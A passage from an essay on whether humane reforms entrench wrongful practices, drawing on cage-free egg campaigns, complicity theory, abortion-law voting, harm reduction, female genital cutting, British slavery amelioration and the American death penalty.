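Total harm doesn't reflect how the harm is distributed. A thousand hens suffering 10 units each and 2,000 hens suffering 5 each have the same total, but someone who thinks it most urgent to help the worst off will prefer the larger flock, because no hen in it suffers as badly. In this respect the formula understates the case for reform. But if most hens in a barn do well and a few are pecked to death, the average may improve while the worst lives become worse. PETA's evidence about cannibalism is therefore more troubling for someone who cares most about the worst-off hens than for someone who cares about the average.

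We can total hours of hurtful pain, but to compare them with hours of disabling pain we need to know how much worse disabling pain is, and no experiment on hens has established that. The question of how many hours without a nest are as bad as a broken keel may have no answer. If it has none, we can say that total harm has fallen only when a reform reduces some harms and increases none. Replacing cages with barns fails that test if barns cause more fractures or more pecking, so doubts about whether harms can be added weaken the case for cage-free campaigns. These doubts do not support PETA's claim that the overall gain is minimal, because that claim also depends on adding harms.

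**Environmental harm.** A count of hens' suffering leaves out the harm that pollution from egg farms does to people and wild animals. In the British model, moving caged production into barns raises emissions by 13.55 per cent, and moving it to free-range farms by 5.84 per cent. If all farms became organic and free-range, emissions would rise by 60 per cent and land use would almost double. Laura Cardenas, an atmospheric chemist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, attributed the difference to the number of animals. But 0.74 per cent more hens could not by themselves produce 13.55 per cent more emissions. The study also cites feed, because caged hens eat less for each egg they lay.

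Leaving out these harms makes cage-free campaigns look better than plant-based ones, as the letter's signatories complain. But if people keep eating the same number of eggs, the same figures make cages look better than barns. Harriet Bartlett, who co-wrote the study, rejects a return to cages and wants farmers to reduce deaths and feed waste in cage-free systems.

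## Whether helping to lessen a wrong makes one party to it

Even if moving hens into barns lowers total harm, the people who bring about the move may share some blame for what happens in the barns. A vet who designs a better barn spares hens pain, but she also helps farmers keep and kill them. If egg farming is wrong, she has contributed to that wrong, although she may still have been right to design the barn.

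How much blame an opponent of egg farming shares depends on what she does. She can ask for barns instead of cages, vote for a law against cages, certify farms that have given cages up, or run a barn herself. Critics call all four "complicit", though they are very different acts.

The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how far she is responsible for helping, how much her help contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In a summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they call someone complicit only if she makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that another person commits. Two people who rob a bank together are not complicit in this sense, because both are robbers and each is fully responsible. The contribution must also be one that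 caused the wrong or might have helped to cause it, so pardoning a robber years afterwards may not count.

A helper can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the account to fertility medicine, she is complicit if she acts voluntarily and knows, or ought to know, both that she is contributing to something and what is wrong with it. Help also counts for more when it is close to the harm or can't be reversed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of an assassination, in which firing the rifle is closer to the harm than obtaining it. A person who helps to make the plan is usually more to blame than one who goes along with it.

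Complicity counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps in Zaire that the killers controlled. The killers took a share of the aid and used the camps to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed because most people in the camps needed food and medicine, and many were children. On this account, a doctor who stayed was complicit and may have been right to stay. Hugo Slim notes in a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E Goodin*, that critics regularly accuse aid workers of prolonging wars and legitimising vicious regimes. Abolitionists accuse welfare reformers of much the same thing.

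| Role | Contribution to egg farming | Can she take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for barns | None, unless the campaign persuades people to go on buying eggs | She can change her message, but some people will remember the old one |
| Voting for a cage ban | None, unless the law reassures shoppers or helps farms to last | A later parliament can go further |
| Certifying barns | Helps farms to sell their eggs | She can withdraw the label |
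| Running a barn | Keeps the hens and sends them to slaughter | Not once the hens are dead |

The Humane League UK's volunteers helped end Noble's use of cages, which is different from contributing to its egg business. But if their campaign reassured shoppers who would otherwise have stopped buying eggs, they contributed to the business too. If they knew the campaign would do this, they were complicit, however much they regretted it. A campaigner therefore can't settle whether she is complicit by examining her intentions alone, because the answer also depends on evidence about whether the reform entrenches the practice.

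A certifier is in a more awkward position because a label is meant to help certain farms sell more. RSPCA Assured also charges businesses to use its mark. The fees pay for inspections, but they give the scheme a financial interest in the success of the farms it inspects. A certifier who thought all farming wrong would want labelled farms to outsell the others but would also want the labelled farms to close. Those wishes would be compatible if she expected labelled eggs to replace worse ones, but she would have to worry about customers who would otherwise have bought no eggs.

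### Voting for a narrower abortion law

Catholic writers have closely examined the voter's position in a debate about what legislators who believe abortion is gravely wrong may do when they can't get it banned. Their arguments start from that belief, which many people reject.

Section 73 of *Evangelium vitae*, Pope John Paul II's 1995 encyclical, considers a vote that would decide whether a more restrictive abortion law replaces a more permissive one. The passage, reprinted in National Catholic Register's *The Gospel Of Life*, allows a legislator to support the restrictive law if the permissive one cannot be completely repealed. She must aim to limit the permissive law's harm, and her "absolute personal opposition to procured abortion" must be well known. Crisis Magazine's *Abortion Legislation Strategy* reports that Catholic bishops in Great Britain had published similar guidance in 1989.

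The condition that people know her views concerns how they will interpret her vote. If everyone knows that she opposes all abortion, few will take her vote for a 16-week limit as approval of abortion at 15 weeks.

But the same section also forbids Catholics to vote for a law that permits abortion, and a law with a 16-week limit permits it before then. Colin Harte, a British opponent of abortion, based his objection on this point in *Changing Unjust Laws Justly* (2005). He argued that a law is unjust in itself if it leaves some of the unborn without protection, and that voting for such a law is wrong whatever the voter intends and however bad the existing law is. He therefore read section 73 as covering only proposals that are not themselves unjust. He also thought opponents of abortion owed solidarity to the foetuses a compromise leaves out, often those that are disabled or were conceived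 in rape.

The legal philosopher John Finnis defended the usual reading in *Helping Enact Unjust Laws Without Complicity in Injustice* (2004) and other papers. He argued that the same wording can have opposite effects in different countries. Where all abortion is illegal, a bill stating that abortion is lawful up to 16 weeks would permit it. Where abortion is already legal up to 24 weeks, the same bill would prohibit it between 16 and 24. A legislator in the second country can choose the bill for that prohibition alone. Earlier abortions stay legal because she lacks the votes to stop them. The moral theologian Angel Rodríguez Luño similarly treats her vote as a partial repeal in *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law*. She removes as much of the old law as she can, he argues, and does not cause the rest to remain.

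A follower of Harte could reply that if the new statute replaces the old one, the remaining permission now comes from a law that the legislator voted for. That is formally true, but the permission would have been wider if she had voted against it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she contributes nothing to the abortions that remain legal unless the new law makes them more secure. Finnis therefore has the stronger argument about complicity, at least for a law that only restricts.

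Some compromises restrict a practice in one way and permit more of it in another. In 1990 the British Parliament lowered the limit for most abortions from 28 weeks to 24, but removed the limit where there was a substantial risk that the child would be seriously disabled. A legislator who opposed abortion and voted for the package would have helped to permit abortions that the old limit ruled out. Finnis's defence doesn't cover the removal of the limit, and Harte's point about solidarity applies fully to it. A similar law for hens would ban cages on large farms and relax the rules on slaughter for small ones.

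Finnis's reasoning applies equally to the other side of the abortion debate. A legislator who believes that women have a right to abortion might vote for a 15-week limit to defeat a 6-week one, and her vote would not make her a supporter of restrictions.

In the United States, anti-abortion activists who reject such compromises call themselves abolitionists. They want the law to treat abortion as homicide from conception, and many would let prosecutors charge women who have abortions. They regard a ban that begins at six or fifteen weeks as permission to kill before then. Incrementalists support such bans as steps toward a full ban and generally oppose prosecuting women. When Louisiana legislators considered a bill to classify abortion as homicide in May 2022, National Right to Life and dozens of other anti-abortion groups published a letter against penalties for women. In 2021, delegates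 to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting had tried to accommodate both camps by amending a resolution against incrementalism so that it rejected an incremental approach only when pursued "alone".

Incrementalists can point to Mississippi's 15-week ban of 2018, because the challenge to it led the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, which allowed states to ban abortion completely. Abolitionists can answer that the number of abortions in the United States rose to more than a million in 2023, as women travelled to other states or ordered pills by post. Both arguments are about what works, so neither answers Harte. He could accept that a 15-week ban led to everything its supporters wanted and still say that they should not have voted for it.

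### Clean needles and injecting rooms

A nurse who gives a heroin user a clean needle does more than ask or vote, because the user will inject with that needle. Many opponents of needle exchanges think that people who choose to take drugs should live with the consequences, and that public services should not help them do something wrong. The bioethicist Travis Rieder, in *There’s a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (Cato Unbound, 2019), calls this view "tragically, catastrophically mistaken". He also warns supporters that repeating that the exchanges work won't answer it.

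Daniel Weinstock, a philosopher at McGill University, distinguishes two reasons for a government to make drug use safer when it could go on trying to prevent it (*Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, 2020). The technocratic reason is that the government can't enforce a ban, so it should limit the damage. The deliberative reason is that reasonable people disagree about whether the behaviour is wrong, so the government should not act as if one side had won. Weinstock prefers the deliberative reason, partly because it helps to explain where harm reduction should stop. Governments also fail to prevent all murders, but nobody reasonably disputes that murder is wrong, so they have no reason to provide safer places for it.

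Welfare reformers mostly rely on the technocratic reason. They campaign for barns because no parliament is about to ban egg farming. The deliberative reason would suit a government that wanted to stay neutral between vegans and people who eat eggs. An abolitionist can't accept neutrality so easily, because she thinks the dispute is about whether people may harm someone else. Drug users mostly risk their own health, although their families and neighbours can suffer too, and they can refuse the needle. Hens bear all the risks of egg farming without having any choice about them.

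Officials have often rejected needle exchanges because they might seem to condone drug use. In April 1998 Donna Shalala, the American health secretary, said the evidence showed that needle exchanges reduced HIV infections without encouraging drug use. The Clinton administration kept its ban on federal funding anyway. Barry McCaffrey, the president's chief adviser on drugs, had argued that paying for needles would signal to children that drug use was acceptable.

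Studies of drug users give little support to that fear. *Syringe and Needle Exchange as HIV/AIDS Prevention for Injection Drug Users* (Watters et al., 1994) covers five and a half years in San Francisco, during which an exchange opened and grew. The median number of injections fell from 1.9 to 0.7 a day, and the share of users who had recently started injecting fell from 3 to 1 per cent. Heroin users may have cut down for other reasons, but if McCaffrey were right, both figures should have risen.

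Injecting rooms, where users inject their own drugs under a nurse's supervision, face the same objection. Vancouver opened one in 2003. In a before-and-after study in the BMJ, Kerr and colleagues (2006) found no substantial rise in the rate of relapse among former users and no substantial fall in the rate of quitting among current users. In a later survey of more than a thousand people who used the room, only one reported first injecting there. Marshall and colleagues (2011) reported in The Lancet that after the room opened, overdose deaths fell by 35 per cent within 500 metres of it, compared with 9 per cent in the rest of the city.

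Not all the evidence is favourable. The economist Analisa Packham (2022) studied American counties where needle exchanges opened during the opioid epidemic and found that HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18 per cent but deaths from opioids rose. If that is right, some exchanges may have made drug use more common or riskier even while they prevented infections. One study can't overturn the others, but it is a reason to keep the question open, particularly since fentanyl has made each injection more dangerous than it was in the 1990s.

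A person can accept that needle exchanges save lives and still feel that a nurse who works at one is complicit. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (2026) discusses a reply by the philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino, who use Gregory Mellema's division of complicity into enabling, facilitating and condoning. Someone who sells a murderer his gun enables the murder, even if he could have bought a gun elsewhere. Someone who tells him where to find the victim facilitates the murder by making it more likely. Someone who endorses it, openly or by implication, condones it. Kirschenheiter and Corvino argue that if drug use is wrong because of the harm that results, a needle exchange does none of these things. A clean needle is not part of what causes an infection, and it makes one less likely.

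Their reply is less convincing to people who think that taking heroin is wrong even when it does no harm. For them, the needle is part of the wrong itself, as the gun was. "Safer supply" programmes, in which doctors prescribe opioids to replace street drugs of unknown strength, are even harder to defend to these people because the doctor provides the drug.

The closest parallel on farms may be the electrical stunners that the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity, has helped shrimp producers obtain. Producers often kill shrimp in ice slurry or let them suffocate, whereas a working stunner can make a shrimp unconscious in under a second. If the wrong is the shrimp's suffering, the charity is in the same position as the needle exchange, but if the wrong is the killing, the charity has supplied part of the equipment. Even so, the stunned shrimp benefits from a quicker death and has no cause to complain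 about it. Only other shrimp would have cause to complain, if stunners made production cheaper and led farmers to breed more of them.

Some resistance to harm reduction has little to do with results or complicity. Porter, in *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, traces much of it to the idea that drug users brought their troubles on themselves and don't deserve public help. To look for such motives, the psychologist MacCoun surveyed Californians by telephone about a wide range of risky activities in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (2013). People who found an activity immoral or disgusting tended to prefer policies that would lead fewer people to do it over policies that would make it safer. Their beliefs about which policy would work predicted their preferences less consistently.

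Such surveys can't show that outrage causes the opposition, and experiments suggest that opponents respond to evidence. Bachhuber and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned about 1,600 Americans to read different messages about naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Facts about naloxone raised support for several ways of distributing it, and facts combined with a sympathetic story raised support more widely.

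Nobody thinks hens did anything to deserve their cages, but outrage may still affect how people judge reforms. A person disgusted by egg farming may dislike the thought of improving it and then look for reasons to believe that improvements fail, though she could still be right that they do.

Supporters of harm reduction don't simply add up harms either. Nicholas King's *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* (2020) argues that the people who run these programmes are motivated less by reducing net harm than by helping those who are worst off. A nurse in an injecting room will revive a man who has overdosed three times that week without asking whether his survival raises or lowers the total harm in the city. Many people who campaign on behalf of caged hens seem to have the same motive.

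### The ritual nick

In April 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, told its members to refuse to perform harmful forms of female genital cutting. Some immigrant families were asking doctors to cut their daughters, and doctors feared that families they refused would take the girls abroad for far more harmful cutting. The Academy therefore suggested that American law might do more good if it let doctors offer a "ritual nick", a prick or small cut to the clitoral skin that removes nothing. It described the nick as much less extensive than the circumcision of newborn boys, and hoped that offering it would win families' trust.

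Campaigners against genital cutting protested, and the Academy withdrew the statement within about a month. Its president, Judith Palfrey, pointed out that federal law forbade even a pinprick and said the Academy did not recommend it. In 1996, doctors at a Seattle hospital had also considered offering a nick to the daughters of Somali immigrants, with the girls' agreement, but gave up the plan after a public outcry.

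Unlike the nurse with the needles, a doctor who nicks a girl does the cutting herself, on a child who has no medical need for it and may be too young to refuse. In Lepora and Goodin's terms she is a principal, so she has to justify the nick itself rather than a contribution to someone else's wrong.

The World Health Organization (WHO) opposes all genital cutting by health workers, including nicks. It argues that cutting has no medical benefit, that it violates the girl's rights, and that a doctor who does it breaks the duty to do no harm. It also fears that doctors' involvement will entrench the practice, because families respect doctors and may conclude that cutting is safe or proper. Doctors who charge for it also gain a financial reason to keep doing it. In April 2025 the WHO published a guideline calling for professional codes that forbid health workers to do it. The WHO estimated that,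 of the women and girls alive in 2020 who had been cut, about 52 million, or roughly one in four, had been cut by health workers. It added that cuts by health workers can be deeper and more severe, so a clinic is not necessarily safer than a traditional cutter.

Egypt has the longest experience of cutting by doctors. In 1994 the health minister allowed it in public hospitals, hoping to make it safer, and reversed the decision the next year after protests. Doctors continued privately. A twelve-year-old girl, Bedour Shaker, died at a clinic in 2007, and parliament made cutting a crime in 2008. By 2014 doctors and nurses were doing most of the cutting of Egyptian girls. But cutting as a whole slowly declined. Surveys found that 97 per cent of married and formerly married women under 50 had undergone it in 1995 and 86 per cent in 2021.

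The decline shows that a practice can shrink while doctors take it over, but it might have shrunk faster without them. In 2001 the anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan, who worked in northern Kenya, argued that opponents of medical cutting had little evidence for their assumption that it delayed abandonment. The evidence is still thin, though it is better for the narrower claim that official approval of a mild form can spread the idea that cutting is a normal medical service. Indonesia's health ministry issued instructions in 2010 for scratching the skin over the clitoris. Many midwives took these as authorisation, and the ministry revoked them in 2014.

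In *Female Genital Alteration: A Compromise Solution* (2016), Kavita Arora and Allan Jacobs proposed that governments tolerate procedures with no lasting effect on a girl's body or its functioning, and continue to ban those that damage it. They thought it inconsistent to forbid nicking a girl's genitals while permitting male circumcision, which removes tissue. The ethicist Brian Earp agreed that this was inconsistent but concluded that the law should protect the genitals of every child too young to consent.

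Even setting consent aside, the compromise helps a girl only if her parents would otherwise have had her cut more severely, and if they stop at the nick. A girl whose parents would have left her alone is worse off. In Sweden, the anthropologist Sara Johnsdotter found that many Somali immigrants had turned against cutting after they arrived. Offering a nick at the local hospital could have drawn some of those families back to the practice. American doctors can also warn parents that taking a daughter abroad for cutting is a crime, and can alert child protection services. The case for a nick is therefore weakest in the countries where doctors have proposed it. It would be stronger where nearly every girl is cut severely and no authority will intervene, because a doctor's refusal would not protect anyone there.

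Campaigners for hens can rarely call on anything like those child protection services. If they refuse to ask for barns, no official will remove the hens from their cages. That makes compromise easier to defend for hens than for girls in Seattle, as long as the campaigner only asks for the barn. The lack of such services does much less to defend a campaigner who starts keeping hens.

### A charity that raises chickens

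Frontier Husbandry intends to do something close to that. Collectively Gary reported in August 2026 that the charity was hiring staff for a commercial farm of broilers, chickens raised for meat. The charity would buy day-old chicks and own them for their six-week lives. A crew would then catch and crate the birds at night, a lorry would take them to a slaughterhouse, and the charity would invoice for them.

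The essay warns that such projects could make the industry more durable. It also disputes the belief behind them, that farming will become more intensive whatever campaigners do. It quotes Aaron Boddy, co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, who said that AI would enable intensification and that this "just seems unavoidable". The essay argues that calling intensification unavoidable is a judgement about who has power, and that campaigners who accept this judgement help to make it true.

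That description of the farm comes from a critic. The charity could defend itself with arguments that people working on related projects have published about their own plans. In *Turning Farms into Welfare Labs*, Boddy (2026) complains that university research on animal welfare is expensive and typically takes three to five years, and that a study of 500 birds may not show what would happen to 50,000 in a real shed. Farmers already try out different lighting and feed, and he wants campaigners to help them test changes that would benefit the animals and to publish the results.

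In *Announcing Spring*, EitanF (2026) argues for developing the technology itself. Spring is a non-profit fund for companies whose products improve animals' lives in ways that farmers will pay for. The main example is machines that identify the sex of a chick inside the egg, so that hatcheries don't have to hatch and kill the males. Hatcheries kill about seven billion male chicks a year. EitanF argues that Germany and France could ban the killing because the machines gave hatcheries a way to comply. Some people fear that such improvements entrench farming. EitanF replies that billions of animals are alive now and that others can work on the system. This is a reason to help today's animals, but it doesn't address whether the improvements will entrench farming.

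The fund takes more seriously the related objection that healthier chickens are cheaper to produce, so people may buy more of them. EitanF answers that when fewer birds die of disease, farmers need to hatch fewer to supply the same amount of meat, and that retailers absorb part of any saving. In a comment, Abraham Rowe welcomed the project but thought that technologies to reduce deaths on farms would often run into this problem. He was more enthusiastic about slaughter equipment, which producers have less reason to buy on their own. By this reasoning, a charity testing technology on broilers would do the most good with improvements that chicken companies would not have paid to develop.

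None of these arguments requires a charity to own chickens. Boddy suggests paying farmers for their data or working with willing ones. Tom Billington, who has run studies on fish farms, points to a scientific reason to go further in reply to Boddy. Farms differ in so many ways that a researcher often can't tell whether the animals did better because of the change or because of how the farmer managed it. A charity with its own sheds could control more of those differences and still work at commercial scale.

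But the charity would also be judging its own farm. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, of the Welfare Footprint Institute, wants independent analysis of research on farms and a guaranteed right to publish unfavourable results. Another commenter worried that the same person might make a change, measure its effect and profit from a favourable finding. The charity would be open to that suspicion because it would be selling chickens and hoping to persuade other producers to copy it.

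The usual defence of taking on such work is that somebody else would do it worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this defence in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job developing them. If George declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will work much harder at it. Williams thought George might still be right to decline, because a person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. The view that only results count implies that George should obviously take the job, which Williams considered a weakness of that view.

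*A modest proposal*, a satire of AI companies posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has vegans use the same defence for opening factory farms. Their imaginary company sets its own limits on suffering and judges whether it has kept to them. It promises to shut down once its research shows that factory farming is irredeemable, but says "We simply haven't reached that conclusion yet." Several readers thought the idea had some merit. One pointed out that scientists already conduct welfare studies on farms, and that people would probably not trust the results if farmers ran the studies.

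George's case is in one way easier to defend than a charity's farm, because the laboratory would employ one chemist whether or not he took the job. A new chicken farm adds to the supply of chickens. Other farmers may cut back a little as the price falls, but probably not by as many birds as the charity raises. The charity could avoid most of this increase by taking over a farm that would have kept operating anyway.

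The charity would still decide how many chicks to order and when to send them to slaughter. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters could accept that if the trials spared enough pain on other farms and the charity let outsiders check the results. An abolitionist could not accept it, because she holds that each bird has a right not to be killed for such a purpose. A reformer who wants the findings but not the responsibility could instead pay an existing farmer to run the trials on chickens he was going to raise anyway. She would not be ordering the chicks, though she might learn less from each trial and would be complicit in his farming to the extent that her money helped him stay in business.

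## Slavery, executions, war and animal experiments after they were made less cruel

If a reform makes a practice last longer, the people who campaigned for it may share the blame for the extra years. Francione expects reforms generally to have this effect. Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, argues more cautiously in *The Contingent Risk of Humane Entrenchment*, published on the Blog of the APA, that making an objectionable practice less cruel can entrench it, depending on the circumstances. Moyn's main subject is American war, but he takes the idea from Leo Tolstoy, who compared humane war with humane slavery and humane slaughter.

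In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei wants armies to stop taking prisoners. He reasons that people would fight far fewer wars if every war were as brutal as possible, so there would be less cruelty in total. Moyn does not find this credible. Tolstoy later moved away from it and, after becoming a pacifist, warned that humane rules might keep war going.

Tolstoy saw two ways this could happen, which Moyn has named. In "the advocate's compromise", reformers bargain with the people who run the practice. To persuade slaveowners to whip less, they concede that slaveowners may own people. In "the beneficiary's bad faith", which requires no bargain, people who gain from a practice take its mildness as proof that they are doing nothing wrong, like the diners in Tolstoy's example who ate humanely slaughtered animals with a clear conscience.

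Historians may find evidence of a compromise in records of the demand that reformers gave up, and evidence of bad faith in what the beneficiaries wrote about themselves. But neither proves that reform made the practice last longer, because we would also need to know when it would have ended without reform.

Moyn does not oppose reform in general. In RevDem's *Samuel Moyn on the US’ Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden* (2021), he calls humane war a good and noble cause and says that entrenchment "may happen sometimes and may not". In Plough's *Tolstoy’s Case against Humane War*, he writes that it is usually good to reform a bad practice, even while organising to abolish it. He is therefore closer to the view that people can reform a practice without endorsing it than to Tolstoy, who considered the whole attempt to make war humane a mistake. He also recommends non-reformist reforms of the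 kind Gorz described.

### Slavery in the British colonies

Moyn told the Center on National Security (2021) that Tolstoy's example of a bad compromise was the decades people spent trying to make slavery more humane instead of ending it. Britain made the most deliberate attempt. It had banned the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery in place. Abolitionists expected that planters would take better care of their slaves once they could no longer import more from Africa, and that slavery would gradually die out. But in Demerara, a sugar colony in South America, the enslaved population fell by 21 per cent between 1807 and 1834, even though planters brought in more people from neighbouring colonies.

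Thomas Fowell Buxton opened a Commons debate on slavery on 15 May 1823, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's proceedings. He was taking over the parliamentary campaign against slavery from William Wilberforce, and he wanted Parliament to free every child born to slaves after a fixed date. George Canning, speaking for the government, offered milder resolutions that promised better treatment now and freedom at an unspecified later time, when it would be safe for the colonies and fair to the owners. The Commons accepted Canning's resolutions.

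This policy was called amelioration. Ministers wanted the colonies to stop the flogging of women, keep whips out of the fields, provide religious instruction, recognise slave marriages and let slaves buy their freedom. Trinidad had no elected assembly to object, so the government imposed the new rules there directly. It also appointed a Protector of Slaves to hear complaints.

Some slaveowners saw amelioration, the policy of treating slaves less harshly, as a way to keep slavery. John Gladstone, a Liverpool merchant and father of the future prime minister, owned several plantations in Demerara. He lobbied ministers to remove any suggestion that better treatment would lead to freedom. He told his manager to stop whipping women and to call the slave drivers "superintendents", because the word "driver" had come to offend the British public. Gladstone considered himself an enlightened employer,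 but slaves under the new regime complained that they had to work harder and for longer hours.

Most planters living in the colonies rejected even this. They feared that one concession would lead to another, and their assemblies delayed or weakened the new laws. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker recalled that in 1823 nobody connected with the planters had doubted that the assemblies would cooperate. Canning had still warned that he would ask Parliament to compel them if they refused.

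In *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, argued that abolitionists were wrong to demand gradual emancipation because it would produce "gradual indifference to emancipation itself". People feel strongly about a wrong when they first learn of it, she reasoned, but the feeling fades as they get used to it, so every year of delay helps the slaveowner. Moderation had not won over the planters either, because they were as furious about gradual emancipation as they would have been about immediate emancipation. She pointed out that nobody thinks a rescue from the jaws of a shark must be gradual. She also thought it perverse to reserve freedom for unborn children while the people who had suffered most remained slaves until they died.

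Heyrick urged people to stop buying West Indian sugar. She compared the British shopper to a receiver of stolen goods and the planter to a thief, and believed that slavery would collapse if a tenth of the population joined the boycott. An Act of Parliament ended slavery instead, but she was right that the planters would not cooperate. The preface to an 1838 American edition credits her pamphlet with converting the leading abolitionists, but most of them remained gradualists for several more years. In 1830 the women's anti-slavery society in Birmingham, in which Heyrick was active, threatened to withhold its donation until the national society removed the word "gradual" from its name, which it did that year.

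In August 1823 more than 10,000 slaves rebelled in Demerara, starting on one of Gladstone's plantations. Many had heard that new instructions had arrived from London and believed the planters were hiding an order to free them. As many as 60,000 people joined another rebellion in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed young children in August 1834, but made most other slaves work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, including more than £100,000 for Gladstone. The slaves received nothing, though Heyrick had argued that if anyone deserved compensation, they did.

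Moyn quotes the historian Winthrop Jordan, who wrote that victories over brutality "left the real enemy more entrenched than ever" because milder slavery gave people less reason to abolish it. Jordan was writing about the United States, where slaveowners controlled the southern legislatures and made their own reforms. Many then defended slavery as a kindness to the slaves, and it took a civil war to end it. His judgement is plausible for the United States but fits Britain poorly. British planters were under orders from a distant parliament and discredited themselves by resisting.

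Spence (2014) argues in *Ameliorating Empire* that the attempt to reform slavery influenced the timing and form of emancipation. Years of negotiating with the colonies taught officials in London to distrust the colonists. When the government proposed abolition in 1833, the colonial secretary supported the proposal by claiming that the colonial assemblies had done nothing to reform slavery since Canning's resolutions. According to Hansard, the planters' defenders denied this and also disputed that a planter could still inflict thirty-nine lashes on his overseer's authority alone.

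Slavery might therefore have lasted longer if more planters had behaved like Gladstone. Amelioration may also have delayed emancipation by a few years, because it gave ministers something to do instead. Even a short delay would have outweighed what the reforms achieved. If slavery would otherwise have lasted ten more years, and laws the planters mostly evaded made each year 5 per cent less harmful, a delay of just over six months would have cancelled the benefit (10/0.95 ≈ 10.5).

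Historians can show that amelioration changed the minds of particular officials and campaigners, but they can't say when emancipation would have happened without it. The Jamaican rebellion broke out shortly before the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the parliamentary seats that planters and their allies had held, and either event might have been enough to bring emancipation. The slaves' own part is clearer, because they used the new rules to complain and rebelled when they thought the planters were withholding what London had granted. Partial reforms were more dangerous to slaveowners because the slaves could hear about them.

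### The American death penalty

American states were reforming executions long before the courts got involved. *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization* (Steiker and Steiker, 2012) traces these reforms from the 1790s, when Pennsylvania limited the death penalty for murder to the worst cases. Supporters of execution often wanted such limits too, because juries were refusing to convict people they did not want to see hanged. From the 1830s, states moved hangings inside prison walls. Some abolitionists supported this, hoping to show that executions did not deter crime, but others later thought that supporting it had been a mistake, because the public no longer had to watch.

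Between 1890 and 1950 many states replaced hanging with the electric chair, and some adopted gas. Oklahoma authorised lethal injection in 1977, and nearly every state with the death penalty followed. Each method was supposed to hurt less and leave fewer marks on the body. The Steikers point out that executions continued alongside these changes for a century or more, so the changes can hardly have made abolition certain.

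Botched executions sometimes did more to end the death penalty than attempts to make it less cruel. In 1906 a Minnesota sheriff hanged William Williams with a rope so long that he landed on the floor, and deputies had to hold him up until he strangled. Newspapers published the details even though state law prohibited it. Minnesota abolished the death penalty five years later.

The Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972 because juries were choosing who would die almost at random. In 1976 it allowed executions under new laws and began to regulate them. Harvard Magazine's *Death penalty critiqued by Carol and Jordan Steiker* (2016) describes this as an experiment no country had tried before. Carol Steiker, a law professor at Harvard, and her brother Jordan, at the University of Texas, concluded in 1995 that regulation had made matters worse. The Court's rules restrained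 the states very little, but they were so elaborate that the public assumed someone was making sure the system was fair. The Steikers partly blamed this false reassurance for the rise in death sentences and executions in the 1990s. If they were right, this is an example of the beneficiary's bad faith, with voters and jurors as the beneficiaries.

Death sentences fell sharply from 2000, and several states abolished the penalty. By 2012 the Steikers believed the same regulations were partly responsible. Prosecutors had good reasons to stop seeking death sentences. Because the Court required juries to hear evidence about the defendant's life, defence lawyers had to specialise and hire investigators, which made trials expensive. Appeals went through state and then federal courts, often for decades, and many prisoners on death row now had little prospect of execution. States had also introduced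 life imprisonment without parole, so a jury could spare a murderer without worrying that he would be released.

Steiker and Steiker therefore use one cause to explain both a rise and a fall. It could produce both, because a false reassurance can take effect at once while costs take years to build up. But murder rates also rose until the early 1990s and then fell, and DNA tests began to show that some people on death row were innocent. Every state is under the same Supreme Court, so there is no unregulated state for comparison. Executions had stopped in 1967. If the Court had left the states alone in 1972, executions might have resumed without the expense that later discouraged them. They might also have ended for good, as they did in Western Europe.

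The search for a painless method of execution has had equally mixed effects. Lethal injection looks like medicine, which may reassure the public, but it depends on drug companies, and from about 2010 many of them refused to supply prisons. States had to look for other drugs and methods. Alabama tried to kill Kenneth Smith by lethal injection in November 2022 but gave up because staff could not find a suitable vein. In January 2024 it killed him by making him breathe nitrogen through a mask, the first execution of this kind. Officials had predicted he would lose consciousness within seconds, but witnesses saw him shake and writhe for at least two minutes. Louisiana adopted the method in 2025.

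Smith's own lawyers had proposed nitrogen. Under the Supreme Court's rules, a prisoner who objects to a method of execution must identify an available alternative with much less risk of severe pain. A lawyer who thinks the state should not kill her client must therefore suggest another way of killing him. Like asking a murderer to be gentle, this does not commit her to approving of the killing. But it lets the state describe the method as the prisoner's choice.

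Executions in American states rose from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025. *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) counted 24 by early September 2026, with ten more scheduled. Florida had carried out 13 of the country's 23 executions by 18 August 2026, while the number elsewhere was falling (Death Penalty Information Center, *Florida’s Outlier Status*, 2026). It reached a state record of 20 on 19 November (Death Penalty Information Center, *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year*, 2026).

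The increase is weaker evidence of public support than it seems, because most of the people states now execute were sentenced many years ago. Courts imposed more than 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s but only 26 in 2024, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI’s 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that jurors were still rejecting them. A governor can raise the number of executions by signing more warrants for people already on death row, even if juries impose few new death sentences. The Steikers' 2012 forecast that abolition was a matter of when and how has not come true, but their account of the fall in sentences has held up well.

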